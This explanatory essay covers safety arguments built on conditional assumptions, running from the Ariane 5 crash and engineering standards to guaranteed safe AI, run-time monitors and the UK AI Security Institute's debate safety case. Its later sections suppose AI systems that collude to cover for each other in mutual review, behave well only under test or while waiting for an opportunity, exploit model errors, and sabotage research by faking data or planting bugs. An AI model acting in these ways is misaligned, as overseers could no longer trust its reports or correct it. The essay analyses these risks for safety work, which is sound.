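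It is less clear how much support line 2 ever had. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, say the analysis was right for Ariane 4. The Inquiry Board agreed that the value could not reach the limit on Ariane 4's trajectory, but found that when the designers left out the protection, nobody fully understood what values the variable might take after lift-off. The antecedent was therefore true for Ariane 4, and a run of successful flights gave it some support, though the original reasoning may have been weaker than Jézéquel and Meyer suggest. The antecedent had no support for Ariane 5. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to study the unprotected variables, and the project's partners had jointly agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements.

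The partners knew about the assumption, and companies at several contractual levels had agreed to it. Jézéquel and Meyer say that the 16-bit limit appeared in an obscure part of a document. The source code contained the four protections but no explanation for omitting the other three, and the unit's specification listed no restrictions on its use. The board concluded that the volume of paperwork had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers, though nobody had meant to hide it.

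### Why the backup and the tests did not help

An overflow in a useless calculation could destroy the rocket because the specification required the unit's processor to shut down after any error. The Ariane programme had planned for random hardware faults, which a backup unit can cover. This was a second conditional argument, and it assumed that the two units would fail independently. Suppose each unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a flight. If the failures are independent, both units fail on one flight in a million, but if the cause is an error in software that both units run on the same data, both fail on one flight in a thousand and the backup gives no protection. On Ariane 5, the backup failed first and the active unit failed about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data, and the computer swung the nozzles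 to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

Tests on the ground could have revealed the problem. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software in a simulation with the actual trajectory, and it failed just as it had in flight. Before the flight, the supplier had tested the unit rigorously for environmental conditions, but not on a simulated Ariane 5 flight, because the specification didn't include the trajectory. The later tests of the whole control system used software models instead of the real units, a choice the project had made in 1992, partly on the grounds that the earlier tests would fully qualify the units. Each set of tests therefore left the trajectory to be checked elsewhere. AI developers later relied in a similar way on test environments being isolated, which nobody had verified.

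Jézéquel and Meyer call the loss a "reuse specification error". They recommend writing such an assumption into the code as a precondition, a condition that must hold before a routine runs. Here, a single line would have required the horizontal bias to be no greater than a stated maximum. They think this would probably have prevented the crash, and their article links to a rebuttal by Ken Garlington. The precondition would have helped mainly by prompting an engineer to compare the limit with the new trajectory, which Jézéquel and Meyer expected any competent quality team to do. An automatic check would not have been enough, because during testing it would have raised an alarm only if the tests had used Ariane 5's trajectory, and during flight it would have raised an error in a unit that shut down on errors.

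In an analysis on a University of Bielefeld website, the computer scientist Gérard Le Lann argues that the rocket's main architect was responsible for specifying what each subsystem assumed about the others, since nobody else could. The Inquiry Board recommended that the project identify every implicit assumption in the flight software, check each one against the equipment's restrictions on use, and give justification documents the same attention as code. In *Ariane 501* (1996), ESA promised that equipment makers would report how their units behave, including when they fail, and that system designers would tell the makers how the rocket would use those units.

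### Standards that pass assumptions on

Several safety standards now require companies to organise this exchange. The table compares three of them with ConSerts, a research method in which the systems themselves check one another's assumptions while they run.

| Scheme | Who states the assumption | Who must discharge it | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (road vehicles) | The component's supplier, in a safety manual | The company that builds the component into a vehicle | The supplier's guarantee does not apply |
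| EN 50129 (railways) | The component's supplier, in its safety case | The system's builder, or the railway operator if the builder passes it on | The case for accepting the system is incomplete |
| UL 4600 (autonomous vehicles) | The vehicle's developer, as a claim with a measurable limit | The developer, using data from vehicles in service | The claim has only the support it had at launch |
| ConSerts | The component's developer, in a digital certificate | The running systems, automatically | The system falls back on a weaker guarantee |

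### Cars: the safety element out of context

A supplier may design a microcontroller or software before knowing which cars will use it. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, allows the supplier to develop the component as a "safety element out of context". The supplier makes assumptions about what the vehicle will need from the component and what surroundings the vehicle will provide, and develops the component to fit those assumptions.

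According to *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guide from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, the supplier records these guesses in a safety manual as "assumed safety requirements" and "assumptions of use", and also writes the component's own safety case. The company that integrates the component must check that the requirements match those of its vehicle and that every applicable assumption of use holds. If either check fails, the component is unsuitable or the integrator must add safety measures. *Certify the Uncertified* (2022), on using the open-source program Jailhouse in cars, adds that a mismatch calls for an impact analysis to work out what the failed assumption affects. If Ariane 5's engineers had been given such a manual, they would have had to check its assumption about the horizontal bias.

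ZVEI warns that integrators can easily overlook this work. The pressure to comply with ISO 26262 comes from contracts, which usually demand it, and from German liability law, under which a carmaker may have to pay damages if it cannot prove that it used state-of-the-art methods. The standard is not a law, and a carmaker can get a vehicle approved without complying with it. An independent assessor should recommend a product only if convinced that it is safe, but in 2020 there was no qualification scheme for assessors. ISO is revising the standard and has a working draft of the third edition of at least one part.

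Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, complain that the first edition told engineers to state and validate assumptions without explaining how. They propose contracts, each of which pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee about its behaviour. Their example is software that moves the lifting arm of a wheel loader, a construction vehicle, to a stored position. One contract assumes that the angle sensor is accurate to 0.02 radians, that the hydraulics deviate by at most 0.01 and that the stored position adds no error. If the software's own command is accurate to 0.01, the contract guarantees that the arm stops within 0.04 radians of the target, because in the worst case the errors add up:

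$$0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.04.$$

The team reused the software in two vehicles. The smaller vehicle often works near the public and needs precision, so it has a better sensor and a code that detects accidental changes to the stored position. With these, the assumptions hold, so the guarantee does too. The larger vehicle works on closed sites and does not meet the assumption about the hydraulics. Its arm might stop further from the target, but the team did not consider this dangerous there and dropped the requirement. The same component therefore needed two different safety arguments, and the contracts showed which parts of the original argument each vehicle could keep.

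A component can also be unsafe without any fault, for example if low sun blinds a working camera. The related standard ISO 21448 covers such weaknesses and treats assumptions similarly. According to *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), suppliers can also derive a target for how often each weakness may occur, and the carmaker must establish that the assumptions hold for the whole vehicle.

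None of these checks can cover an assumption that nobody wrote down. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) points out that a company can follow a standard's procedure for finding assumptions without ever arguing that it has found them all. The paper calls for assurance cases to include an argument that the list is complete, so that an auditor can challenge it.

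### Railways: conditions that move up the chain

EN 50129, the European standard for electronic signalling, calls these assumptions safety-related application conditions. For example, the safety case for a train-detecting sensor might assume that its cabinet stays below 70 °C and that staff test it once a year. The company that builds the signalling system can meet the first condition by fitting a fan. It cannot test the sensor every year for decades, so it passes the second condition on to the railway operator. The standard requires the system's safety case to show that the builder has either met each condition from the components' safety cases or restated it as a condition of the whole system.

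When the builder passes on the yearly test as a condition, it discharges that condition only in the logician's sense. The test becomes an "if" in the builder's conclusion and still has to be done. This is legitimate as long as someone later in the chain can meet the condition. The operator is last in the chain, so any condition that reaches the operator must become part of someone's working routine, or the safety argument fails.

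BSI's *BS EN 50129* (2026) is the British version of the latest edition of EN 50129, which replaces the 2018 one. European countries have until 31 May 2029 to withdraw conflicting national standards. One aim of the standard is to let a country accept a generic product that another country has already approved, so a component may be used far from the people who first assessed it. CENELEC's *prEN 50129* (2024), a draft of this edition, has separate clauses on managing application conditions and on dependencies between safety cases.

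An incident in Wales shows how the last link can fail. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes how four trains ran on 20 October 2017 while the signalling system was not sending them temporary speed limits. One approached a level crossing at 80 km/h instead of 30. The data had failed to load when a computer restarted the evening before. The system's designer had relied on signallers to catch such a failure by checking a display, but the display wrongly showed the speed limits as loaded. The argument therefore depended both on signallers checking the display, which they could do, and on the display being right, which they could not ensure however diligent they were.

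### Autonomous vehicles: testing the claims in service

ISO 26262 and EN 50129 concentrate on checks before a system enters service. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, adds checks that continue afterwards. It requires developers to attach safety performance indicators to the claims in a safety case. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and a result beyond the threshold is evidence that the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt.

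Suppose a developer claims that its cars pass too close to a cyclist at most once in 10,000 passes. At that rate, 20,000 passes would produce at most two such events on average. Seven events would be strong evidence against the claim, because cars that just met the limit would produce at least seven in fewer than one in 200 samples of that size. The developer would then have to find out which assumption failed, such as an assumption that lanes in the city are as wide as those on the test tracks, which may be false.

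UL 4600 leaves the choice of thresholds to developers, so a lenient threshold can make an indicator worthless. Indicators work best when a claim fails gradually, or when the first failures do little harm. If engineers had tracked the horizontal bias on every Ariane 4 flight, they would have seen safe values each time, and the first measurement beyond the limit would have come from an Ariane 5 that was about to break up. An indicator can't replace rechecking the assumptions before a system moves to a new setting.

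### Certificates that a machine checks

Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation developed conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, for systems that first connect to each other while running. Engineers prepare each certificate in advance. It lists several possible guarantees, each with conditions that the system can check against another system's guarantees or its own measurements.

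Consider two trucks driving in convoy at 80 km/h, or about 22 metres per second. If both can brake equally hard, the second truck needs a gap of at least its speed multiplied by its delay in braking. The certificate of the second truck might read:

| Guarantee | Condition | Delay | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe at a gap of 10 m | The lead truck guarantees a radio warning whenever it brakes, and the radio link works | 0.1 s | 2.2 m |
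| Safe at a gap of 25 m | The second truck's own radar works | 0.5 s | 11 m |
| None; the driver takes over | None | | |

The software always uses the strongest guarantee whose conditions hold. If the radio link fails, the truck drops back to 25 metres. Engineers have already shown that each guarantee holds under its conditions, so the software only has to check those conditions, which it can do many times a second.

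ConSerts could not have prevented the Ariane 5 failure unless someone had thought to include the horizontal bias as a condition. They also depend on assumptions that the software does not check. In the truck example, both gaps are less safe than they appear in the table if the lead truck has better brakes than the second, and no condition in the certificate covers brakes.

### Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI

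A frontier AI model may gain new tools, users and instructions every month after release, and any of these can undermine its original safety case. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (December 2024), Carmen Cârlan, Francesca Gomez and colleagues proposed linking each claim to the evidence and indicators that support it, as UL 4600 does. When something changes, software can then flag the affected claims so that people can revise the argument. The team demonstrated the method on a template for a safety case about a model's hacking abilities. They stressed that the original argument still has to be right, above all for the most severe risks.

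This leaves a gap when a model becomes part of a product. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) observe that work on frontier safety cases had looked at a model's abilities apart from any particular deployment. They define a general-purpose model as one created without explicit consideration of the final system. In the car industry's terms, such a model is an element out of context, and the safety of a product that uses it depends on assumptions that one party has to hand over and another has to check. Habli and colleagues propose a single case that combines the argument about the model with arguments about the system around it and its social effects.

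In 2026 dynamic safety cases were still mainly a research proposal, although the EU's Code of Practice already asks AI developers to state when a safety justification would stop holding. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act physically, warns that changes in hardware, software or human behaviour can invalidate a previously well-supported claim. It proposes a scale from T0 (no substantiated trustworthiness) to T5 (trustworthiness that lasts through controlled changes). The scale is meant for research and future standards and is not a certification scheme.

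### The assume-guarantee rule

The survey also warns that separately verified components can fail together if their assumptions conflict. Computer scientists have a rule for combining components safely. Suppose component 1 guarantees B whenever A holds, and component 2 guarantees A whatever its surroundings. Then the two together guarantee B:

$$\frac{\langle A\rangle\; C_1\; \langle B\rangle \qquad \langle \text{true}\rangle\; C_2\; \langle A\rangle}{\langle \text{true}\rangle\; C_1 \parallel C_2\; \langle B\rangle}$$

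Each triple gives an assumption, a component and a guarantee. "True" stands for no assumption, and $C_1 \parallel C_2$ means both components run together. The rule is modus ponens for components, because $C_2$ guarantees A, and $C_1$ guarantees B if A holds.

On Ariane, $C_1$ was the inertial reference system, A was "the horizontal bias stays within range" and B was "the conversion never fails". $C_2$ was the rest of the rocket, including its flight programme. $C_2$ kept the horizontal bias within range on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5, so B no longer followed.

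A developer with two AI systems that review each other's work might use the rule in a circle. The developer trusts System 1 because System 2 has reviewed it and found nothing wrong, and an honest reviewer would have reported any dishonesty. The developer trusts System 2 for the same reason, with the roles reversed. This gives two conditionals, "if System 2 is honest, System 1 is honest" and "if System 1 is honest, System 2 is honest". Suppose both are true.

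| System 1 | System 2 | If 2 is honest, 1 is | If 1 is honest, 2 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | True | True |
| Honest | Dishonest | True | False |
| Dishonest | Honest | False | True |
| Dishonest | Dishonest | True | True |

The first and last rows both fit, so the conditionals establish that the systems are alike but not whether they are honest. More favourable reviews don't help if two dishonest systems would cover for each other, because the developer would see the same reviews whether the systems were honest or dishonest. Evidence from outside the circle does help. If separate tests make it 90 percent likely that System 1 is honest, and the conditionals are certain, it is 90 percent likely that both systems are honest.

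### When a circular argument works

Some circular arguments are valid because they proceed by steps in time. Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy published a rule of this kind in 1981. Applied to the two AI systems, it needs three premises:

1. Neither system does anything harmful at step 0.
2. If System 2 has done nothing harmful up to and including step $n$, System 1 does nothing harmful at step $n+1$.
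3. If System 1 has done nothing harmful up to and including step $n$, System 2 does nothing harmful at step $n+1$.

It follows that neither system ever does anything harmful. If one did, there would be a first harmful step. Premise 1 rules out step 0. If the first harmful step came later, both systems would have behaved well until then, so by premises 2 and 3 both would behave well at that step too, which is a contradiction.

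The delay of one step is essential. If each system's good behaviour depended on the other's at the same step, both could turn harmful together without breaking either conditional, as in the last row of the table. The argument also fails for guarantees with no deadline, because there is no first moment at which such a guarantee is broken. For example, if each system will eventually report a fault provided the other eventually does, both can stay silent forever without breaking either conditional.

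For the two AI systems, a developer might secure premise 1 by having people check every action at the start. Premises 2 and 3 are much harder to support. A dishonest system could behave well for a thousand steps while it waits for an opportunity, and its partner's good record would not stop it from misbehaving at the next step. Stopping it would require a mechanism such as a lock that releases an action only after the partner has approved it. Even then, the partner must review the action honestly, and a record of harmless behaviour does not guarantee that it will.

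## Guaranteed safe AI: proofs that hold relative to a model of the world

The seL4 proof needs a model of a processor. An AI system that drives a car or orders medicines can do harm in many more ways, so a proof of its safety needs a model of much more of the world. In May 2024, seventeen researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, proposed building such models and proving AI systems safe within them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of methods with three parts:

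- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification within the world model.

One proposed example is an AI system that designs DNA sequences for a laboratory to make. The world model relates the structure of molecules to disease, the specification rules out sequences that could help someone produce a pathogen, and the verifier checks that each sequence's risk stays below a set bound.

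The researchers think tests alone cannot give enough confidence in a powerful system. A self-driving car may cover a million miles without trouble, but that record no longer applies if other drivers become more aggressive once they get used to such cars. A deceptive AI system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it.

The proposal grades each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

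| Part | Bottom of the scale | Partway up | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | None; the training data contains the assumptions implicitly | Level 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | No model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0 to 7) | None | Level 3: handwritten rules for a few limited properties | Everything that people might want, in every context |
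| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | Level 4: automated testing that adapts its inputs to fool the system | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, where the developer at least knows how much of the system's behaviour remains unchecked. One system can mix levels. For example, a robot might have a rigorous model of its own sensors and a much less rigorous one of the people around it.

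### The guarantee as a conditional

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, supports work on this idea. Its list of *Funded projects* describes a proof certificate as an argument that "a controller composed with a world model satisfies its specification". This sentence does not mention the real world or the deployed system. To conclude that a deployed system is safe, a developer needs a conditional with three antecedents:

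1. If the world model covers every effect that matters,
2. and the specification rules out everything that people would count as harm,
3. and the system that runs is the one that the verifier checked,

then the deployed system does no harm, or does harm with no more than the stated probability.

Dalrymple and colleagues make the first antecedent part of their definition. A system counts as guaranteed safe only if its world model includes all potential future effects relevant to the specification. The proof alone therefore can't show that a system is guaranteed safe in their sense. Somebody also has to show that the model omits nothing relevant, which the verifier can't check because it works inside the model.

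The second antecedent is easiest to support when safety has a narrow technical meaning, such as two aircraft never coming within a set distance of each other. It is much harder to support for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because people disagree about what counts as harm and because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it. Developers can instead use a measurable proxy that usually correlates with harm, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that the proxy may stop correlating with harm once a capable system optimises for it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

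The third antecedent often fails, though it looks like a formality. A developer may update a model after verifying it, and attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. The antecedent also matters when one organisation gives a proof to another. Nora Ammann, who directs ARIA's programme, writes in its current plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe it concerns "the system in question, and not some other system".

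### ARIA's programme and its change of direction

David Dalrymple, the proposal's first author, launched ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which has a budget of £59 million and runs until the end of 2027. Under the original plan, a "gatekeeper" would let an AI system act only when its output came with a proof of safety. ARIA would pay for mathematical tools, for a non-profit organisation to develop the necessary machine learning, and for tests in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. According to Ammann, another aim of the programme was to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

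In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part, for which it had set aside £18 million, and moved the money to the mathematical tools. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so many of the abilities ARIA had planned to pay for seemed likely to emerge without its funding.

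ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on systems that control physical processes and moved its applications work to cybersecurity. Its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper offers less protection when people can get the same abilities without one. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The change moved the programme to software, where the first antecedent is easiest to support, though neither explanation is that world models proved too hard to build.

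An earlier project shows how much work it takes to establish that assumption elsewhere. A team led by the start-up HASH, which wanted to use AI safely in the supply of medicines, interviewed more than 80 people who work in the industry and built mathematical models of their supply chains. The team could not have worked out by proof how a warehouse handles a late delivery.

ARIA now funds eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, with targets ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. In its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA warned that the specification may be incomplete, the threat model (the list of attacks considered) may omit real attacks, and the software and hardware assumed to be correct in the proof may fail in deployment. ARIA therefore planned for a separate red team to attack what each project builds. In every eight-week cycle,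 the builders have six weeks to build and verify a component, the red team has one week to break it, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target.

If an attack succeeds, the red team's report should help identify which assumption failed. A week of failed attacks is weaker evidence, since a better-resourced attacker could spend a year on the same component. But it does provide evidence about the deployed code and its surroundings, which the proof cannot do.

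The verifier has advanced the most of the three parts since 2024. The proposal described proofs about even simple properties of software as a very heavy burden, but Anthropic's library proofs took only a few weeks. The computer scientist Alcides Fonseca lists several more projects in *Full-stack verification is the new trend*. In one, the company Harmonic used an AI agent to prove that a faster version of a C library for very large numbers is equivalent to the original. Another company, SF-Tensor, is formalising the low-level language of Nvidia's graphics processors. A third, &Truth, plans to prove AI-generated software correct, and its team includes Clark Barrett, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal. All these projects concern software or chips. ARIA also funds tools that help people audit the specifications and assumptions behind such proofs.

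### Working out what a neural network must get right

Many systems contain a neural network that is too large to verify. A year before the proposal, researchers at NASA, Carnegie Mellon University and Boeing published a way to prove something useful about such a system without analysing the network (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*). They studied an experimental aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates from each picture how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing, and a controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

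The team split the system into two parts. They could model the controller and the aircraft's movement exactly, but they treated the camera and the network as unknown and possibly wrong about everything. They then computed the weakest assumption about the unknown part that is enough to keep the modelled aircraft safe. "Weakest" means that the assumption demands nothing unnecessary, because any network that violates it can lead the aircraft into danger.

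The computation works as follows.

1. Check that the aircraft is safe when the network is always right. If it is not, the fault lies in the controller.
2. Let the estimates take any value, and add an error state that the model enters whenever the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far.
3. Work backwards from the error state. If the aircraft can go from some situation into the error state whatever the network does next, count that situation as an error too.
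4. Merge the situations that somebody who saw only the chosen signals could not tell apart. If any of the merged situations is an error, treat them all as one.
5. Allow every sequence of signals that the model can never produce, since it can do no harm.
6. Delete the error state and every step that leads to it. The sequences that remain are the weakest assumption.

The simplest version of the model is small enough to follow by hand. It divides the taxiway into a middle band, within 2.7 metres of the centre line, and an outer band on each side. The aircraft points roughly straight (within about 12 degrees), left or right. The controller can steer it straight, left or right. Seven combinations of position and direction can occur.

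| Where the aircraft really is | Commands that keep it safe |
|---|---|
| Middle band, pointing straight | Any |
| Middle band, pointing left | Straight or right |
| Middle band, pointing right | Straight or left |
| Left band, pointing straight | Straight or right |
| Left band, pointing left | Right |
| Right band, pointing straight | Straight or left |
| Right band, pointing right | Left |

In the last row, going straight would take the aircraft off the taxiway and turning right would take it past 35 degrees, so the controller has to turn left. It does so for three of the nine possible estimates: the correct one ("right band, pointing right"), "middle band, pointing right" and "right band, pointing straight". The aircraft therefore stays safe if the network gets either the position or the direction slightly wrong. If the network gets both wrong and outputs "middle band, pointing straight",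 the controller goes straight and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

Engineers can use a condition like this as a requirement for the network. It is more lenient and more relevant to safety than the usual test, which counts every wrong estimate as a failure. The team's industrial partner used these conditions to help decide what to require of the network. The team left using the conditions to train a network for future work.

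### Watching the assumption at run time

Under the assume-guarantee rule that the Ariane example illustrated, the aircraft is safe if the first half is safe under the assumption and if the camera and network satisfy it. The computation establishes the first condition. The second cannot be proved, because the network is too complex and nobody can write down every effect of light and weather on a picture. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore turned the assumption into a monitor that stops the system when an estimate would violate it.

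The aircraft uses a network to estimate its position because its true position is unavailable, so the researchers also computed a version of the assumption that refers only to the estimates. In the simple model, a monitor for this version needs seven states, one for each row of the table. It can track the aircraft because the estimates determine the controller's commands, and the commands determine exactly how the aircraft moves in the model.

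The monitor stayed small as the model grew. With three bands across the taxiway, the model of the controller and aircraft had 99 states, and computing the monitor took less than a tenth of a second. With 101 bands, the model had 92,709 states, the monitor had 301, and the computation took about 82 seconds on a laptop.

The team used a second tool to confirm that the modelled aircraft never breaks either safety rule when the monitor is running. They also calculated how often the monitor would step in, using the network's error rates on 11,108 pictures. The probability of an intervention approached 1 as the run got longer for both versions of the network, though more slowly for the more accurate one.

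The published error rates show why. Suppose the aircraft starts in the middle band, pointing straight. There is a 29 percent chance that a wrong estimate makes the controller turn right. That turn puts the aircraft in the right band, pointing right, where only a left turn is safe. There is then a 26 percent chance that the network's next estimate produces a different command. This sequence and the much rarer errors on the other side together give the monitor about an 8 percent chance of stopping the system by the second step.

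The monitor makes the safety of the modelled aircraft independent of the network, so it doesn't show that the network is good enough. A poor network would cause frequent stops. In the model, a stopped system stays where it is. A real aircraft needs something else to bring it to a halt, and that backup needs a safety argument too.

The first half of the system also assumes that the real aircraft moves as the model does, which might not be true. In the simple model, an aircraft that points straight and goes straight never leaves its band. But "straight" includes headings up to about 12 degrees off. An aircraft rolling at 5 metres per second and pointing 10 degrees to the right drifts right by about 0.9 metres every second. If it starts 5 metres right of the centre line, it leaves the taxiway in under four seconds. If the network reports "middle band, pointing straight" throughout, the controller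 keeps going straight, and the monitor raises no alarm because the table allows that command. Narrower bands would not fix this, because the team divided only position more finely and kept the same three directions.

Later researchers have paid more attention to assumptions of this kind. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) sets out to systematise the assumptions behind guarantees for systems that combine software with physical machinery. It builds on earlier methods for automatically finding assumptions about a system's surroundings and for monitoring them. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an AI agent should learn its world model from experience while building a simpler version that a verifier can analyse. The paper cites methods for measuring the error that this simplification introduces. For the taxiing aircraft,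 such a measurement could have revealed the drift, but it would cover only the conditions in which it was taken, such as a dry taxiway.

### The objection that the model may not match the world

Critics of guaranteed safe AI object that no proof can show that a model matches the physical world. Checking a formal description against an aircraft or a human body requires observation, because mathematics can only relate it to other formal descriptions. A proof about a world model is therefore conditional on the model being right, which is the hardest part to establish. The critics add that biology and chemistry have no complete set of rules from which to build a model, and that even with such rules, nobody could collect enough data about the starting conditions.

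Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated* that some proposals would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this. They hope that some world models could be derived from the laws of physics, but acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not determine whether a molecule is toxic to people, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

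Proponents of guaranteed safe AI respond to doubts about the world model by arguing that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that might be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and the Ariane 5 failure shows the value of writing assumptions down. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and this argument gives no reason to believe any particular world model.

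"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also argues that if an AI system can plan well enough to endanger humanity, then accurate world models must be possible, because the system needs one to make its plans. This argument is less convincing because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a verifier needs a model that covers every plan the system might choose. People might also be unable to read the AI system's own model, and would then have to trust the system they were trying to verify.

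**Conservative models.** The proposal's more practical reply is that a model does not have to be exact. It can list everything a pedestrian might do instead of predicting what they will do, and the verifier can check that the system is safe in every case. The proof then rests on the assumption that the list includes the real behaviour, which is much easier to believe than that a prediction is right.

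The drawback is that a system may be safe in practice but impossible to prove safe. One could correct the taxiing model, for example, by letting an aircraft that goes straight either stay in its band or drift into a neighbouring one. The monitor that receives only estimates would then be almost useless. After one command to go straight from the middle band, the aircraft might be in any of the three bands. Turning left is unsafe in the left band, turning right is unsafe in the right band, and going straight is unsafe in both, so the monitor would have to stop the aircraft at the next step. Another sensor that measured the true position would solve the problem, but the argument would then depend on that sensor.

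A developer can also put a number on the doubt. If the model has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, and a proof covers $n$ steps, then the system meets its specification in the real world with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

Suppose each step lasts a second and the model has a one in a million chance of being wrong at each.

| Length of deployment | Steps | Guaranteed probability of meeting the specification |
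|---|---|---|
| An hour | 3,600 | 99.6 percent |
| A day | 86,400 | 91.7 percent |
| 30 days | 2,592,000 | 7.5 percent |
| A year | 31,536,000 | Practically zero |

These are minimums, and a wrong model need not lead to harm. But a 99 percent guarantee over a year would require an $\varepsilon$ of about three in ten billion. Somebody has to estimate $\varepsilon$ from observations, so the objection still applies, now to that estimate. The estimate may also be too low for a capable AI system. A system that searches for plans that look good in the model will tend to find the places where the model is wrong, much as it would exploit a flawed specification.

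**Run-time checks.** Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the deployed system for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and handing control to a simpler, trustworthy backup if any appear. The taxiway monitor checks the network but not the model of the aircraft. Comparing the aircraft's measured movement with the movement the model predicted could have revealed the drift within a second or two.

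Such checks only partly answer the objection. Like the indicators in UL 4600, they work best when the model fails gradually, and they miss harm that becomes visible only years later. The backup must be safe in the conditions the main model failed to predict, so its safety argument must rest on weaker assumptions.

The proposal also suggests time-limited deployments, after which the system shuts down unless the developer verifies it again. Shorter periods make verification easier but do not by themselves reduce the risk over a year. In the example above, 365 daily guarantees of 91.7 percent multiply to the same probability as one guarantee for the whole year. Renewals reduce the yearly risk only if the developer uses them to find and correct errors in the model.

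Proponents can also choose narrow problems where the model is simple. The proposal lists several, including building computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, chips that work only in permitted places, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark described turning a neural network that had learned to add numbers into ordinary code, then proving that the code adds any numbers correctly. The objection hardly applies to that example because arithmetic needs no model of the physical world.

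This reply is the strongest where it applies, and ARIA has adopted it. ARIA restricts its central claim to "pure cyber" attacks, which work by sending data to a computer. The possible behaviour of code is bounded in a way that people's behaviour is not. The reply also has a precedent in a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, where systems that included seL4 withstood sustained attacks by a red team, in one case on a manned helicopter.

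ARIA acknowledges that the restriction leaves out attacks that trick employees, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with suppliers' products or measure a machine's physical emissions. It estimates that pure cyber accounts for only 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks. The narrower the domain, the less a proof shows about a general-purpose AI system. A proof that a synthesiser refuses every sequence on a list does not cover a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed, or an AI system that persuades someone to use an older machine. Hatfield-Dodds favours verifying more software for reasons similar to ARIA's, but does not consider it a substitute for work on the safety of AI systems themselves.

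## The UK AI Security Institute's debate safety case: safety if the system is honest

Nobody can yet write a world model or a formal specification for an AI system that does open-ended research, so a safety case for such a system needs some other support. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, published in May 2025 by Buhl, Pfau and two colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, outlines how a developer could one day base a safety case on the system's honesty, and marks where evidence is missing. The researchers call it an alignment safety case because it argues that the system won't cause serious harm even though it could. They do not think the argument is strong with current techniques.

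In the sketch, an AI company uses an agent built on a language model to do AI research. A typical job would have taken a person 5 to 15 days in 2025, such as deciding how a tool that lets a model operate a computer should store its context. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send in a question, let the agent use the machines freely for perhaps 12 hours, take out something like a research paper, and reset the data centre. A second copy of the model, the oracle, advises the developers but cannot run code. The oracle needs its own safety argument, and the combination needs another because the two copies might coordinate.

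The main danger is sabotage. An agent with goals of its own could fake data, run a misleading experiment or leave a bug in the code, and the company might rely on the result when it decides how to make its next model safe.

In this safety case, an agent is honest to the extent that its answers are correct. Unlike in ordinary usage, an innocent mistake counts against the agent's honesty, and a true but misleading statement counts as honest.

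### How debate training works

Developers often train a model by having people rate its answers. This stops working when people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Geoffrey Irving, who also co-wrote the safety case sketch, proposed debate as a remedy in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Two AI systems, usually copies of one model, argue about an answer. A judge decides which is right, and training rewards the winner. The judge doesn't have to understand the whole answer, because the debaters keep narrowing the dispute until only a small point is left to decide.

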